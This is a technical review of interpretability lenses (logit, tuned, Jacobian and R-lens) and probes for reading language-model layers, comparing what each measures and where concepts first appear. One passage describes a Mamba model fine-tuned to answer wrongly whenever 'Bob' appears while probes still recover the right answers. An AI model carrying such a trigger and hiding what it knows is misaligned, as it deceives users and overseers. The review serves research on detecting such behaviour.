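Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at layer 10, and the final layer gives it 5%, which is also how often "the" comes next. An agent with the layer-10 beliefs would charge one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar whenever the next word is "the". Someone who bought a ticket after every prompt would earn an average of four cents per ticket, and would need to know only the direction of the bias to do so.

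The argument shows that the logit lens's series of predictions isn't the belief of a coherent agent, but not whether the cause is the lens or the network. Training scores a language model only on its final output, so the intermediate layers don't have to hold coherent probabilities. Belrose and colleagues attribute the bias to the lens, which is reasonable because a simple correction removes most of it.

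The same argument supplies the kind of anchor psychometricians look for. If average belief in each token must be the same at every layer, any change in the average reading must come from the lens, and a researcher can subtract it. This correction cannot reveal a real change in average belief across all text, because it assumes there is none, but changes on particular prompts remain visible.

### Building the tuned lens

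The tuned lens corrects the logit lens in two steps. The logit lens treats the missing updates as zero, and Belrose and colleagues first replace that zero with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer. In the two-number example, adding $b_{10} = (3, 0)$ changes the layer-10 reading from (1, 2) to (4, 2), and the apparent change in the model's prediction disappears.

A constant can't help if the layer uses different directions. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of the activations, which describe how the coordinates vary together, grew less alike the more layers lay between them. So they added a matrix $A_\ell$ that maps the layer's coordinates to those of the output layer:

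$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the tuned lens is just the logit lens, and training starts from that point. It then adjusts each translator to make the lens's output match the model's final output, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\right)\right]$$

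over ordinary text. The target is the model's own distribution rather than the word that actually came next, so the translator has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model doesn't know. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, some 66 million tokens in all. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and also lower perplexity, which means that it predicted text better.

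Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same improvement over the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent networks. Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and decode output tokens, and at its earliest layers the tuned lens still returned the input token, despite its trained translators.

The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the layer after which the top prediction stops changing, and tested whether it was greater for harder examples, meaning those that Pythia 12B took longer to learn in training. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between prediction depth and learning time was 0.585 with the tuned lens, which suggests that harder examples need more layers, but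 −0.340 with the logit lens, which suggests the opposite. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

### Moving a translator to another layer or model

A translator trained at layer 10 can also run on activations from layer 30. Belrose and colleagues tested this for all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B. They measured the transfer penalty, which is the increase in cross-entropy loss (the average surprise at the next token) when a translator trained on one layer is used on another. Penalties were low overall, especially between neighbouring layers. They tended to be lower between layers whose activations vary in similar ways, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the penalty and the similarity of the two layers' covariance matrices.

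This is close to a direct test of whether the same instrument works at two depths, but the penalty also depends on how well each layer supports prediction. Belrose and colleagues subtract the translator's loss at its home layer, and later layers generally allow better predictions than earlier ones. Suppose a layer-10 translator has a loss of 4.0 at layer 10 and 3.5 at layer 30, where layer 30's own translator achieves 3.0. The penalty is −0.5, an apparent gain, although the layer-10 translator does 0.5 worse at layer 30 than layer 30's own. From layer 5 onward, a few coordinates have outlying variance. Translators from these layers had higher penalties when tested on earlier layers than translators from earlier layers had when tested on these. Belrose and colleagues link that asymmetry to the outlying coordinates, but subtracting the home-layer loss would also increase it. And because the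 loss is an average over all text, a small penalty doesn't guarantee that the readings for "Vienna" carry over.

Belrose and colleagues also applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined the translators with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a corpus of general text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations about being helpful and harmless, the two lenses did not differ significantly. They concluded that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses.

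That seems fair for most purposes. But a token of English text covers roughly four bytes, so the worst case is more than one bit per token, which isn't negligible. The test also covers only one pair of models and only next-token prediction, not any particular property such as truth.

### Does the model use what the lens uses?

A trained lens might succeed by using features that correlate with the output but that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues took the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction by setting every activation's value along it to the dataset average. They then removed the same directions from the model's activations and ran the remaining layers. A direction's influence on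 the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model, and they found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model.

A second experiment tested whether the effects were similar in kind as well as in size. In Pythia 160M, the team took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced an activation's values along them with those from another input chosen at random. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. These changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

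So the lens doesn't seem to depend on incidental features. But both experiments use the final output as the standard, so a lens that predicts that output accurately would pass them whether or not the layer had already reached that answer.

### The ideal tuned lens is a forecast

The training objective determines what a perfect tuned lens would measure. Write $P$ for the model's final distribution on some input and $q_h$ for the lens's output on activation $h$. The same activation can precede different final outputs, because the later layers bring in information from other token positions, which the lens doesn't see. The objective splits into two parts:

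$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, q_h)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v P(v)\log q_h(v)\right]$$

The first part doesn't involve the lens. For the second, take all inputs that share the activation $h$, and let $m_h(v) = \mathbb{E}[P(v) \mid h]$ be their average final probability for token $v$. Their contribution is

$$-\sum_v m_h(v)\log q_h(v) = H(m_h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m_h \,\|\, q_h)$$

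where $H$ is entropy. The lens affects only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $q_h = m_h$. The ideal lens is therefore

$$q^*_h(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(v) \mid h\right]$$

The ideal lens gives the model's average final output over all inputs that share an activation. If the model finally gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.9 for half of those inputs and 0.1 for the other half, the ideal lens gives 0.5 for all of them. A real tuned lens can only approximate this average because it is limited to a matrix and a constant.

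A forecast of the model's output can differ from what the layer represents. Suppose that at layer 10 the stream holds "Austria" and "capital", and that the model doesn't retrieve the city until layer 20. If those two nearly always lead to "Vienna", the ideal lens gives "Vienna" a high probability at layer 10. The forecast is correct, but layer 10 doesn't yet represent the answer. Trained lenses tend to skip intermediate steps in this way, according to work that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites.

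The gap matters more when a model has information it doesn't report. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answers when the name appeared. An ideal tuned lens trained on prompts with "Bob" would show the wrong answer as soon as the activation revealed both the question and the name, because the model would give that answer. Someone who interpreted the lens's output as the model's belief would conclude that the model had never represented the right answer.

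The tuned lens's predictions also depend on the text it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models example questions with wrong answers, followed by a new question. The lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last. If the lens had perfectly predicted the model's final output on those prompts, its accuracy would have been at chance at the early layer too. But it was trained on ordinary text, where similar activations usually lead to better answers.

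### Why zero bias isn't enough

Removing the average bias leaves this problem untouched, because every ideal forecast is unbiased. Averaging the forecast over all activations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^*_h(v)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}[P(v) \mid h]\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[P(v)\right]$$

whatever the activation contains. Imagine replacing a layer's activations with random noise and training a lens on the noise. The best it can do is to return the model's average output every time, with "the" at perhaps 5%. This lens has exactly zero bias and would pass the test that the logit lens failed in GPT-Neo, yet it measures nothing.

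Passing the belief-updating test is therefore necessary for a coherent belief but far from sufficient. The same is true of smooth convergence on the final answer. The lens is trained to predict that answer, so if its predictions get closer with depth, the later activations are more informative about the output. This would also be true if the model settled on its answer abruptly.

Unlike ordinary refitted probes, the tuned lens lets us compare amounts across layers, because all its translators are trained to predict the same quantity on the same scale. If the predicted probability of "Vienna" rises from 0.3 to 0.8 between two layers, and both translators are well trained, the later activation predicts that word more strongly. Psychometricians would allow such a comparison only under scalar invariance. But the quantity is the expected final output, and calling it "what the layer believes" needs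 a separate argument.

### Common words in the early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to describe how predictions develop and also tested the lens itself. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of those early predictions had changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses, which later layers refine. With the logit lens, the top predictions at the same early layers are mostly rare tokens. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers, since most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

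The researchers worried that the tuned lens might favour common words, because KL divergence gives frequent tokens more weight in training. They compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average at the final layer. The averages matched for the tuned lens but not for the logit lens. They also retrained the tuned lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

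The retraining is good evidence against the specific bias they had in mind. The matching averages are weaker evidence, because any well-trained forecast has them, even one made from noise. A forecast from an uninformative activation would also rank common words highest. Gupta and colleagues similarly explain that, without any information about the text, picking a common token is the best strategy. The disagreement is over whether that guess comes from the model or the lens. If layer 1 holds almost nothing about the next word, the lens will return "the" even though nothing in the layer favours it.

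Their better evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use the lens. They took activations from a model classifying the sentiment of a sentence and inserted them at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still chose among A, B, C and D when the activations were inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted at a late one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. In Llama3-8B it didn't, partly because the lens ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top words. The experiment therefore supports using the lens to estimate when an activation commits the model to an output in three of the four models.

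### Studying depth with the logit lens

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens instead because they wanted to know how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, "rather than what it would become after further processing". Their models read short family stories and had to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, the lens gave family words a very high probability from around two-thirds of the way through the layers. Some larger models reached plausible answers at earlier layers for short chains of relations than for long ones.

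In almost all of the models, the probability of family words then dipped in the last layers. For the longest stories, the right answer was Phi-4-Reasoning's top token up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end, where the top token was often a blank line for filling in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the prompt format doesn't suit the model. A formatting token overtook the answer, which could happen without any change in how the model represented the family relationships. To distinguish this from a change of answer, they also recorded the top-ranked token among the family words alone, a sensible precaution when tracking a lens score over depth. An ideal tuned lens would have predicted the blank before it appeared, so the dip would look smaller or start earlier.

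A lens can also mislead us about how early a model forms its prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the divergence between the logit lens and the final output as evidence that the second half of the layers mostly refines a prediction. A falling divergence could equally mean that the activations are moving into the output layer's coordinates. The conclusion is safer because it also rests on experiments that skipped layers, where skipping a layer in the second half of the network had much less effect on later computation than skipping one in the first half. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) acknowledges that its two measures based on the logit lens "exhibit some instability".

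### Image patches, irrelevant attributes and steering

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, tested lenses on models that take images as input. Such a model converts each patch of an image into a vector and passes it through a language model as if it were a token. A judge, GPT-5, decided whether any of a lens's top five words related to the patch. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The tuned lens helped slightly in one pairing of language model and image encoder and hurt in three:

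| Models | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With Krojer and colleagues' own method, which compares each patch with stored activations of words in sentences, 62% to 77% of patches were interpretable in the same pairings. Neither vocabulary lens recovered much of the information present in the patches.

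The forecast derivation suggests that training didn't help because the tuned lens learns to match the final output at the patch's position, and that output predicts the next token rather than describing the patch. For example, in an image containing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned continuations such as "es" or "potato". In OLMo with CLIP, the tuned lens improved the early layers but lost 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. It may have correctly forecast an uninformative output, or the translators may have needed more data. They trained on about 1.15 million image tokens, compared with 66 million text tokens in the original recipe.

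In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that tuned-lens readings also contain information that has little to do with the question. They asked three models whether an object was in an image, recorded the lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, and trained probes on those scores. The probes recovered much of the information about attributes of the scene, including ones the question hadn't mentioned. For a question about a blue sphere, the attributes tested included the sphere's size and material. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Two images that both contain the object can therefore produce different scores across the layers for reasons unrelated to its presence.

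In some studies, the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can stand in for closed ones, repeated its analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses and found no evidence that they significantly changed the results. This check used only 100 prompts and a single training run.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a large difference between the two lenses when it used their scores to predict which layer would respond best to steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's output. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised the score at layer 27 of a Qwen model from 0.002 to 0.576, fixing an obvious failure of the logit lens. But on Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens predicted the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so only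 for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens predicted layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24, the best layer. The study explains that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses. The tuned lens's translator can make an answer readable at layer 21 by converting it to the output layer's coordinates, but a steering vector added at that layer isn't converted.

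## The Jacobian lens and disagreement over when a concept appears

A tuned lens predicts the model's final output, so it can miss the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which is meant to show those steps. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, next or later in the text. The paper also uses it in safety audits.

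With any lens, a word's onset layer is the first layer where the word ranks near the top. Two lenses applied to the same model can give onset layers sixteen layers apart, so the onset layer from one lens isn't necessarily where the concept first appears in the network.

### Averaging derivatives

A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of a very small change in an input. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, one for each pair of input and output coordinates. Here the input is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

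$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

On a single prompt, the derivatives would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever use that prompt makes of it. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. The lens multiplies an activation by the averaged matrix, then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

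$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the formula is the same as the logit lens. The matrix matters when a layer stores information along different directions from those the output layer uses. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the output layer uses the first as the logit for "Vienna" and the second as the logit for "Prague". If layer 10 stores them in the opposite order and later layers swap them back, an activation of (1, 2) at layer 10 represents "Vienna", but the logit lens gives "Prague" a probability of 73%. The Jacobian includes the swap and turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives "Vienna" 73%.

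The Jacobian lens doesn't correct for constants, though. If the later layers add (3, 0) for every prompt, the derivative of that addition is zero, so the lens leaves it out, as the logit lens does. In the measurement model's terms, the Jacobian lens adjusts the loadings but not the intercepts.

### Why a derivative needn't jump to the answer

According to Barez and colleagues, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a representation influences the output.

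A small example shows how the two aims can lead to different results. Let $x$ be 1 when the stream at layer 10 holds both "Austria" and "capital", and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the later layers add 1 to the logit for "Vienna" whenever $x$ is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The best straight line through the two cases has a slope of 1, so a lens trained to predict the output will give "Vienna" a higher score at layer 10 when $x$ is 1. But a tiny change to $x$ near 0 or near 1 has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero in both cases. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't show "Vienna" at layer 10, since the model only retrieves it in later layers.

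*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit if the activations are normally distributed. In the example, the activations fall into two clusters, so the two slopes differ. A linear map also can't reproduce any curvature in the later layers. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. The Jacobian lens is therefore least accurate at early layers.

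### Three bands of depth

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took readings at 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. In roughly the first third of the model, the top-ranked words were mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the words named abstract concepts relevant to the task. In the last few layers, they were predictions of the next token.

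One prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "arithmetic" and "math" highly in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it ranked "edly" highly, which is the rest of the word the model was copying.

The researchers placed the boundaries using several statistics, including how far a few words stood out from the rest of the vocabulary and how long a word stayed top-ranked from one token position to the next. Both measures were low in the first third of the layers and rose at about the same depth. But both are computed from the lens's output, so the low values could mean either that the early layers held no concepts the model could put into words or that the lens failed to decode them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open.

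They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer they measured where the activation lay between its positions for the two unblended names. In the early layers, the activation shifted roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near the position for one country or the other and switched abruptly when the blend crossed a threshold.

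This is good evidence that something in the model changes at about that depth, although the switch sharpened gradually between layers 21 and 42. It isn't evidence that the earlier layers don't represent the country. The switch might explain why the lens fails at those layers. Once the response is flat on both sides of a threshold, a small change to an ordinary, unblended input barely affects the later layers. A derivative taken from an early layer through the switch would therefore be close to zero even if that layer represented the country clearly.

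The best evidence for the lens's timing comes from giving Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came only in the final layers. To check this order without the lens, the researchers took average activations from prompts with different intermediate results and added the difference between them at one layer at a time. Changing 21 to another number changed the model's answer only at around layer 71, changing 42 did so at around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers, which matches the depths found with the lens.

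Even here, the measured onset depends on the threshold. All three numbers began to rise together early in the middle band and separated only near the top of the ranking. A researcher who counted a number as present once it entered the top few thousand words might have found almost the same onset for all three.

### The tuned lens's early jump to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on the same prompts. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at similar depths, but only word fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower down in some of its readings.

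The quantitative comparison used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A concept counted as found if it was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and the results were combined over a range of values of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing in the poetry and evoked-concept sets, where the next token was only a line break or a full stop.

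The lenses ranked in the same order when tested by intervention. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions. An example is replacing "spider" with "ant" when the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

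These results support using the lens to find intermediate concepts, but not to determine the layer at which they first appear. The researchers counted a hit at any layer, so a lens that showed "Mars" twenty layers late would get the same score.

In the same comparison, the linear part of the tuned lens was almost the identity in the first third of the network. Nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens there came from its learned constant, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions at those depths therefore mostly reflect what the model tends to output in general, much like the forecast from a layer of pure noise.

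An earlier onset under the tuned lens can therefore mean that the logit lens missed a computation that was already there, or that the tuned lens anticipated a result the model hadn't yet computed. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a model from units designed to be interpretable and found that the tuned lens revealed the abstract computation behind a completion several layers before the logit lens did. Oskin attributes this to the tuned lens's change of coordinates, which would support the first explanation. The Mars prompt suggests the second. The difference between the onset layers isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

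The size of the difference depends on the threshold as well. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top word was correct at every layer of a model with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. From its figures, one can work out where each lens first passes a given accuracy:

| Accuracy reached | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
| 20% | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
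| 30% | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |

With a threshold of 10%, the lenses disagree by a third of the network. With the higher thresholds, they disagree by a single layer.

### The R-lens and the early layers

The R-lens, released in August 2026, is a variant of the Jacobian lens designed for early layers. Its developers suspected that errors build up as derivatives are computed backwards through the network. They kept the averaging, the normalisation and the unembedding, and changed only the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

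Suppose a normalisation step divides an activation of (3, 4) by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the activation to (6, 8) gives the same output, so the derivative in that direction is zero, as if the activation had contributed nothing. The R-lens treats the divisor as a fixed 5, so the coefficient is 1/5, and multiplying it by (3, 4) recovers the whole output. When the network multiplies two signals, 2 and 3, the derivatives are 3 and 2. Multiplying each signal by its derivative and adding the results gives 12, twice the actual product. The R-lens halves both derivatives, which gives 6. The R-lens also treats the nonlinear part of the MLP's activation function as a constant.

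With these rules, the inputs multiplied by their coefficients add up to the output at each of these steps. The R-lens therefore estimates how much of the output the current activation accounts for, while the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the activation would affect the output. These quantities are slightly different, so we should expect some disagreement between the lenses even if both work perfectly.

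In practice they disagree a lot at early layers:

| Token in the prompt | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan", in a question about Michael Jordan's sport | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "sushi", in a question about a capital city | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | "against" | Layer 4 | Never |

On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens's advantage was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent in the smallest models tested.

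To test whether the R-lens's directions affect a model's answers, the lens's developers took 30 two-step questions and removed the direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token of the prompt, in either the first half of the layers or all of them. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the Jacobian or logit lens's direction, except in two smaller models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

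This is good evidence that the R-lens finds directions the model uses. It doesn't confirm that "basketball" was present at layer 4, because the developers removed each direction across a range of layers, and did so at the end of the prompt rather than at "Jordan".

They also used linear probes to estimate how early a lens could succeed. For each category, such as athletes, they trained a probe to distinguish ten concepts and noted the first layer where it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens's onset layers were much closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens's. For landmarks, the R-lens was even earlier than the probe, so the probe's layer can't be a true limit, and the developers call it crude. A probe may also be able to distinguish ten athletes by their names alone, before the model has retrieved anyone's sport.

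The R-lens's developers conclude that the early layers do contain concepts the model could put into words, and that the Jacobian lens misses them. That seems right for facts closely tied to a single name, such as Jordan's sport. It's less clear for the abstract content that Gurnee and colleagues found in the middle band, such as a judgement that a search result is fake, because such content may take more layers to form.

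The choice of positions to average over can also change the readings. Yan and colleagues found that in each layer of Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total strength of the derivatives. They rebuilt the Jacobian lens for the same model using only the strongest 20% of pairs. Across six tasks, an intermediate concept then reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7.

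### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters). In the medium model (355 million), it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and did better at the other by one place in the ranking.

On 60 prompts not used for fitting, the test recorded how highly each lens ranked the word the model would predict next. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that word was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The implementation seems sound, because it reproduced the logit lens exactly when an identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

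The result contradicts Gurnee and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because they also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next word. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, it was further from the model's output than even the logit lens. They regard this as a feature, because they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. The GPT-2 test didn't test their main claim, because it didn't look for intermediate concepts that the model leaves unstated, such as "Mars".

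The test's second measure, the log-probability each lens gives to upcoming words, is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose. At layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens gave each of the next five words a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, or a probability at least 3,000 times smaller. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5 nats one word ahead to 7.3 nats five words ahead. This is evidence against the idea that the Jacobian lens captures what the model will say later, at least in these models. But the lens's scores aren't calibrated as probabilities, and the words that actually come later are different from concepts the model uses without saying them.

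The fitting data were also limited to 30 sequences at first, but increasing this to 150 made little difference. In Sonnet 4.5, as few as 10 prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform competing methods at finding intermediates. The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens.

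The choice of models may be the main reason for the result. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. A separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B did reproduce findings from the original paper, with only 25 fitting prompts. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't seem to improve on the logit lens for every model, and its advantages on large models don't necessarily carry over to small ones.

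The GPT-2 test also showed that a lens can score well without measuring anything meaningful. A version of the Jacobian lens that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens rank well on average whatever the prompt, so researchers need to check which tokens the lens ranks highest as well as compare average ranks.

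### What an onset layer is evidence of

If a lens first shows "Japan" at layer 14, and the reading isn't a forecast, then something in the layer-14 activation disposes the model towards saying "Japan", so the concept was present by layer 14. This doesn't establish whether the concept was present at layer 13, since the R-lens may show it at layer 2.

Even when a concept is completely absent from the lens's output, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent it. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to classify a signal it calls "direction". At layer 27 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the lens scored 0.332, close to chance, while a linear probe scored 0.507 and a small neural network 0.626. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap with verb tense. Past-tense sentences raised the score of a tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the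 lens's ranking.

In the reverse case, the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, and "python" rose in the lens while the output of a probe for Python code hardly changed. The researchers had removed from these probes whatever the lens's directions could detect, so the probes measured a property of the text while the lens measured how disposed the model was to name that property. A concept therefore need not first appear at the same layer in both.

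The tuned lens tends to show an answer too early because it forecasts the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens tends to show concepts too late because its errors are largest far from the output. For example, if the tuned lens first shows "red" at layer 38 and the Jacobian lens first shows it at layer 80, the model probably retrieved the colour somewhere in between. The onset is then best reported as a range, since either layer alone would be misleading.

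Showing that a concept first appears at a certain layer takes more evidence than showing that it is present by that layer. One lens is enough to show presence if intervening at that layer changes the output in the expected way, as it did for 21 and 42 in the arithmetic prompt. For a claim about where a concept first appears, two lenses that tend to err in opposite directions should put the onset at about the same depth, with the same threshold, and a method that doesn't use the unembedding should support that estimate. The Jacobian lens and the R-lens can't provide this check for each other, because they share the averaging and the unembedding, and both can miss a concept that has no single-token name.

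Agreement between lenses near the output is also weak evidence, because all the lenses converge there. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applied both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to AI agents that give in to a majority, left out the last layer because the two lenses are identical there. For its main readings of an instruction-tuned Gemma model, it also fitted a new lens to that model and used one fitted to the base model only as a secondary check. This prevents a difference in fitting from being mistaken for a difference in the layer where a concept first appears.

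*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on a single word by averaging the Jacobian lens's directions for several words that express doubt and subtracting the average for words that express certainty. This suppresses whatever the two groups share, so a change that raises both sets of scores equally should have little effect on the result.

A lens that detects concepts late can still show the order in which they appear, but only if it is about equally late for every concept. The Jacobian lens detected "basketball" sixteen layers later than the R-lens did, and "Japan" twelve layers later. When lags differ by four layers, two concepts that appear less than four layers apart under one lens could appear in the opposite order under the other.

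## Checking whether a direction and its scale carry over between layers

Unlike lens scores, a probe's scores for truth or preference have no known end point, so researchers comparing them between layers have to use the activations to check whether the direction and scale carry over. The direction is worth checking first, because rescaling can't correct a wrong direction.

### Testing every probe at every layer

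The researcher fits a probe at each layer and computes the cosine between every pair of weight vectors:

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|}$$

The cosine between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researcher then runs each probe, unchanged, on the activations from all the other layers. The results form a transfer grid, with a row for each training layer and a column for each test layer.

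Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built such a grid for preferences. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, used its choices to estimate how much it favoured each task, and trained linear probes to predict those estimates at 20 of its 62 layers. Even at layer 2, the predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the estimates. The correlation rose smoothly to 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly, so the curve of refitted probes shows no sign of a break.

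Among layers from about 26 onward, a probe trained at any layer made good predictions at any other, and the cosines between these probes were at least 0.5. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to the late ones, and transfer between the two groups was poor both ways. Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as "a single axis held stable across most of the network". That is fair for roughly the last 60% of the layers, but it doesn't apply to a comparison of layers 10 and 30, which belong to different groups.

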